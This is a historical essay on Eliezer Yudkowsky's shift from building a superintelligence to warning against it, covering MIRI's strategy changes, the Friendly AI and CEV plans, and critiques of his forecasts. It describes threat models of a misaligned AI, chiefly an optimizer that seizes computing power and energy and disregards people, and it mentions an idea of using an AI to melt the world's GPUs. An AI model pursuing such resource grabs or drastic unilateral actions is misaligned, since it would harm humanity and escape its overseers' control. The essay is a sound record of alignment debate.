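Yudkowsky dated the real break to late 2002. That April he had circulated a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" that contrasted natural selection, which is blind, with human thought, which can look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether the AI he described was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it. He later compared this reply to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers.

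Yudkowsky changed his mind while working on a science-fiction story, which he never finished. As he recounted in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular event to happen, and therefore also the earlier events that led to it. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, yet it steered the world towards one result. When he had only human intelligence and natural selection to compare, he had seen a contrast between them. The third example showed him what they had in common. All three were optimization processes, his term for anything that squeezes the future into a narrow part of what is possible.

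The word "goal" had misled Yudkowsky because it suggests somebody who wants things. Such a being might reflect on its goals, grow wiser or realise what its programmers had meant. An optimization process needs only a model that predicts the results of each action and a rule, called a utility function, that scores those results. If someone reverses a chess program's scoring, it will search just as hard for ways to lose, and more searching will not make it play to win. Similarly, an AI with the wrong utility function would get better at steering the world towards the wrong result.

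Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 goal system and concluded that it would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He did not spell out the steps, but they are fairly easy to reconstruct. An AI that does not yet know what is worth doing has reason to collect whatever would help with almost any goal, such as computing power and energy. If it never finds an objective goal, it keeps collecting and has no reason to leave people alone.

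A commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind. Roko also saw no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one, and warned against deciding to build a utility maximizer just because it is easy to describe. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the model well but thought the insight was still valid. He was right on the question of morality, because one possible superintelligence with bad goals is enough to refute the claim that all of them would be good. His claim that his own design would certainly have wiped out humanity is less secure, because he also doubted that the design was coherent enough to do anything definite.

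Another commenter remembered most of this happening about a year earlier, and being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. Its first public version dates from April 2001, so the commenter may have been remembering when Yudkowsky accepted the need for Friendly AI. If Yudkowsky was right that the insight came after the "Levels of Organization" draft, it came in April 2002 or later.

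### The decision to stop

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he then refused to tell himself he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also took no comfort in never having had any code to run, since he had fully intended to write it. He decided he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." This was hard to say in his field, where people gave credit for working programs, or at least for being ready to write one as soon as they had funding.

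He also explained how he had written about the danger for so long without changing course. He had accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, and later that an AI's goals mattered, but he had never felt that his own project could fail. It was easier to imagine someone else getting there first. He had used that fear to argue that a project which delayed to work on safety would lose to others that did not care about it.

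The argument has some force, because the last factor in his formula depends on which group is first. Suppose more careful work raises a project's chance of making its AI Friendly from 0.3 to 0.5, but lowers its chance of beating other AI projects from 0.8 to 0.4. If the other projects would never make their AI Friendly, the extra care lowers the chance that the first AI is Friendly from 0.24 to 0.20.

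Yudkowsky answered that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the best project available could kill everyone if it was not good enough. In terms of the formula, he now believed that his old design had no chance of success, so everything would have been lost if the first project to finish had used it. He wrote that only one rule could have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Such a rule protects people from the mistakes of whoever follows it, but not from a rival who does not wait. It is incomplete as general advice, though it was sound advice for someone with his 1997 design.

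MIRI dates the institute's move to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, to around 2003. In April that year Yudkowsky told SL4, another futurist mailing list, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to Timelines, he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. He had evidently not given up on building an AI, but he was no longer about to start.

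Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work as a whole. On the front page of his personal website, he asks readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." On another page he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The later cutoff covers "Levels of Organization", which he no longer considers useful for building an AI, although he thinks it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. Both disclaimers cover the plan, but he did not reject every opinion in it. In 2008 he still thought the technology enthusiasts of his youth had been more or less right about the harm that government regulation would do.

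## What Yudkowsky kept, and what critics make of the episode

After 2002 Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superintelligence would be good by default. He still expected an AI to improve itself very quickly, and he still wanted his institute, or a group like it, to build the first such AI. He also still saw the work as a race, but the main rival was now other AI projects instead of nanotechnology.

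### The aim of building a Friendly superintelligence

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) hoped to launch a Friendly superintelligence before anyone else "throws something together" that could improve itself but had no safe goal. Steadily increasing computing power made it easier to stumble on a dangerous AI by trial and error, but in his view it did not help with Friendliness at all.

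Most of the document is about what a Friendly AI should do. Yudkowsky imagined a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. The AI would similarly predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. If the predictions were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

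The programmers would not have to define volition perfectly, because the AI would first use their definition to work out what code humanity wanted it to run. Yudkowsky therefore still relied on the AI to correct its makers, but he had changed his mind about who should decide. The plan's first answer had been Yudkowsky himself, whereas he now called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. He admitted that they would still choose the starting definition, and presumably they would also choose when to switch the machine on.

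Yudkowsky remained as confident as ever about how fast AI could advance. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he imagined a small team that has a few deep insights, goes down to a basement and writes an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself". He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week.

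In 2011 Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that his long-term goals were "the same as ever". He had spent several years writing about rationality because he had failed to interest enough people in AI without first teaching them the basics. He next planned to finish the mathematics of self-modifying AI, then build the AI and run it.

The mathematical problem was how to be sure that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had an informal argument that it would want to. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Proving this for an AI was much harder, because the AI would have to trust its own reasoning, and a result called Löb's theorem limits how far it can. The theorem is that if a system that can do arithmetic proves "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove all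 its own proofs correct would have to prove this statement even when P is "1 = 2", and so could prove that 1 = 2. Yudkowsky did not know how to design an AI that avoided the problem.

Yudkowsky's colleagues were less certain that MIRI should build the AI. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, described a compromise that he and Yudkowsky had reached over the bylaws early that year. MIRI would create a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary.

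That October, Yudkowsky still summed up the mission as "just go do it", according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said the AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", but it did have to come from a project that had designed it for safety from the start. He had little hope of handing useful results to another team just before it finished. Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, was less convinced, and argued that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add safety to a project.

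MIRI gave up the aim in stages. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) recalled a deliberate switch "around 2016", but was unsure of the date. By this account, the goal changed from an AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes to a more limited one that would stabilise the world while people, probably uploaded ones, solved the full problem. Another commenter used an AI research tool to trace the limited version to a web page that Yudkowsky created in June 2015.

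The main technical effort ended later. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the search for new foundations for AI that people could align had "largely failed". Statements from the time therefore show that the original aim was still in place in October 2013, and that by December 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main route to even a limited version of it. The 2016 date for the switch between these aims depends on one person's memory.

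People who knew MIRI disagree about whether it still planned to launch an AI itself in those later years. One commenter, who spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembered a plan to do research, build up the field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Another remembered discussions there about using an AI to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on.

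### From building to public warning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In 2023, after GPT-4 impressed its staff and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than the staff expected, it turned to policy and communications. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had lost hope of a technical solution in time and had gained some hope of an agreement between governments. It wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to create the legal and technical means to halt it later. MIRI (2024) wrote that its communications strategy was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

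This is close to the opposite of the plan, in which Yudkowsky treated regulation as an obstacle and would have addressed the general public last. He has also reversed the order in which he wants the technologies to arrive. In 1999 he told den Otter that the world could not wait for uploading. According to MIRI, he and Soares now think that people should first enhance their own minds, for example by uploading, and leave aligning AI to the smarter humans who result.

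In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human being will die. MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising appeal that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI also published a draft treaty alongside the book.

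For 2026, MIRI planned to hire more staff, help others raise the alarm, and turn its treaty proposals into steps legislators could take immediately. It projected a budget of about $8 million for the year.

### The forecasts and what happened

Nobody built a superintelligence by 2010, or by 2020, when Yudkowsky had expected one without any special effort. There was no nanowar either, but this counts more against his date for nanotechnology than against his claim that war would follow, which nobody can test until the weapons exist.

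His choice of programming as the first big market turned out much better. Programmers now widely use AI to write code, although it relies on large neural networks instead of the hand-written domdules he planned. These networks learn from enormous amounts of data, and even their makers cannot tell how they work just by inspecting them. They also need vast computing power, and companies rather than volunteers have built the leading ones.

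Yudkowsky expected an AI that was good at programming to help build its successors, and this has begun to happen. It is less clear how much this speeds up progress, because each advance may be harder to find than the last.

Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, that it has spent plenty of time there. What happens when an AI can do all AI research without people is still an open question.

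### Whether the old errors count against the new warnings

In 2022, Garfinkel used the early forecasts to argue that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more than those of any other clever person who has studied the subject for a long time. By then, Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought this was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's old belief about nanotechnology, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

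*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* adds other examples. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably in 2008 or 2010. In its introduction to Flare, the institute promised that the programming language would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel also thinks events since the 2008 debate have supported Hanson, who put more weight on computing power and data, though Yudkowsky believes they have supported his own position more.

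Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had been very young and had since publicly disowned his early work. One compared the nanotechnology example to digging up a high-school essay that its author had marked at the top as a dumb opinion. Garfinkel later replied that very few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation in response and spend years on it. This is a fair answer, because Yudkowsky had acted on the forecast and asked others to fund the work.

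Garfinkel also argued that the retraction covered the wrong mistake, since Yudkowsky had written about failing to see the alignment problem but not about his overconfident forecasts. This is only partly right, because Yudkowsky did confess to overconfidence in 2008, when he admitted that he had never felt his own project could fail. He did not, however, examine the dates he had predicted.

A more serious objection was that Garfinkel had picked only bad examples. He had said so openly, but a reader of his link-post on LessWrong asked why anyone would post something they knew to be misleading. Without knowing how many forecasts Yudkowsky had made, readers could not tell from six failures how often he was wrong. In the later reflections, Garfinkel explained that he had read many old documents, formed an impression of Yudkowsky's record and written down the examples that came to mind first. He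 conceded that he should have explained this at the time, and either defended his claim about deference properly or dropped it. But he still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Another critic replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that Yudkowsky had been right to take AI seriously long before most people did. On this view, we should use a pioneer's record to decide which ideas deserve attention, not to settle exact probabilities. Garfinkel responded that the probabilities now matter a great deal, because people will set different priorities for a 5% risk than for a 99% risk. The old errors seem a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's stated probabilities, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular argument of his is sound.

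Collier tests one of those arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern AIs will have alien goals because engineers grow them through training instead of crafting them by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft an AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself.

Collier complains that the book barely defends its expectation of a sudden leap, even though she thinks its near-certainty depends on one. Yudkowsky denies that his case needs one. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion would normally make it stronger, but his history gives some reason for suspicion here, because in the 1990s he also found a new reason, nanotechnology, for a project he had already chosen.

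### Whether he backtracked far enough

In 2008 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about his decision to stop asked whether he had reconsidered if AI was still the best route once he knew that Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The commenter quoted a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered them his ideas if somebody would put up at least $100 million a year. But he wrote that too few people cared and that computers kept improving. He had therefore considered the alternative and rejected it for lack of money and time, much as he had in the plan.

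Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, attacked the strategy from the other side in the same discussion. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building a powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could see what the problem required while worrying about their rivals and how much time was left.

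In 2004, Wei Dai urged the institute to publicise the dangers of AI and look into enhancing human intelligence instead. In 2025, he argued that the plan to build a Friendly AI had been a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team would have relied on its own disputed philosophy and gained enormous power without the consent of a world that did not trust it. The team also could not have known whether it had found every hidden flaw. In his view, the plan was reckless unless the team was careful enough never to switch the AI on, which would have made the plan pointless.

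Suppose a design has ten independent flaws, each fatal, and the team has a 90% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even if it does, it cannot tell whether there is an eleventh. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have found holes in systems with published security proofs, years after those systems came into wide use. Yudkowsky's team would have had to work quickly and in secret, without that kind of outside scrutiny.

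Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, replied that a very bad plan can still be the best one available. He argued that if somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, a large international project would probably have had most of the same faults. He also doubted that enhancing human intelligence would help, since today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe.

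Dai's last charge was that the plan had drawn others into the race. Legg first came across the idea of human-level AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and founded DeepMind after Yudkowsky had introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes argued that this resulted from talking about AI, which Yudkowsky could have done without trying to build one. That distinction is fair, but in 2000 Yudkowsky was talking about AI to get one built.
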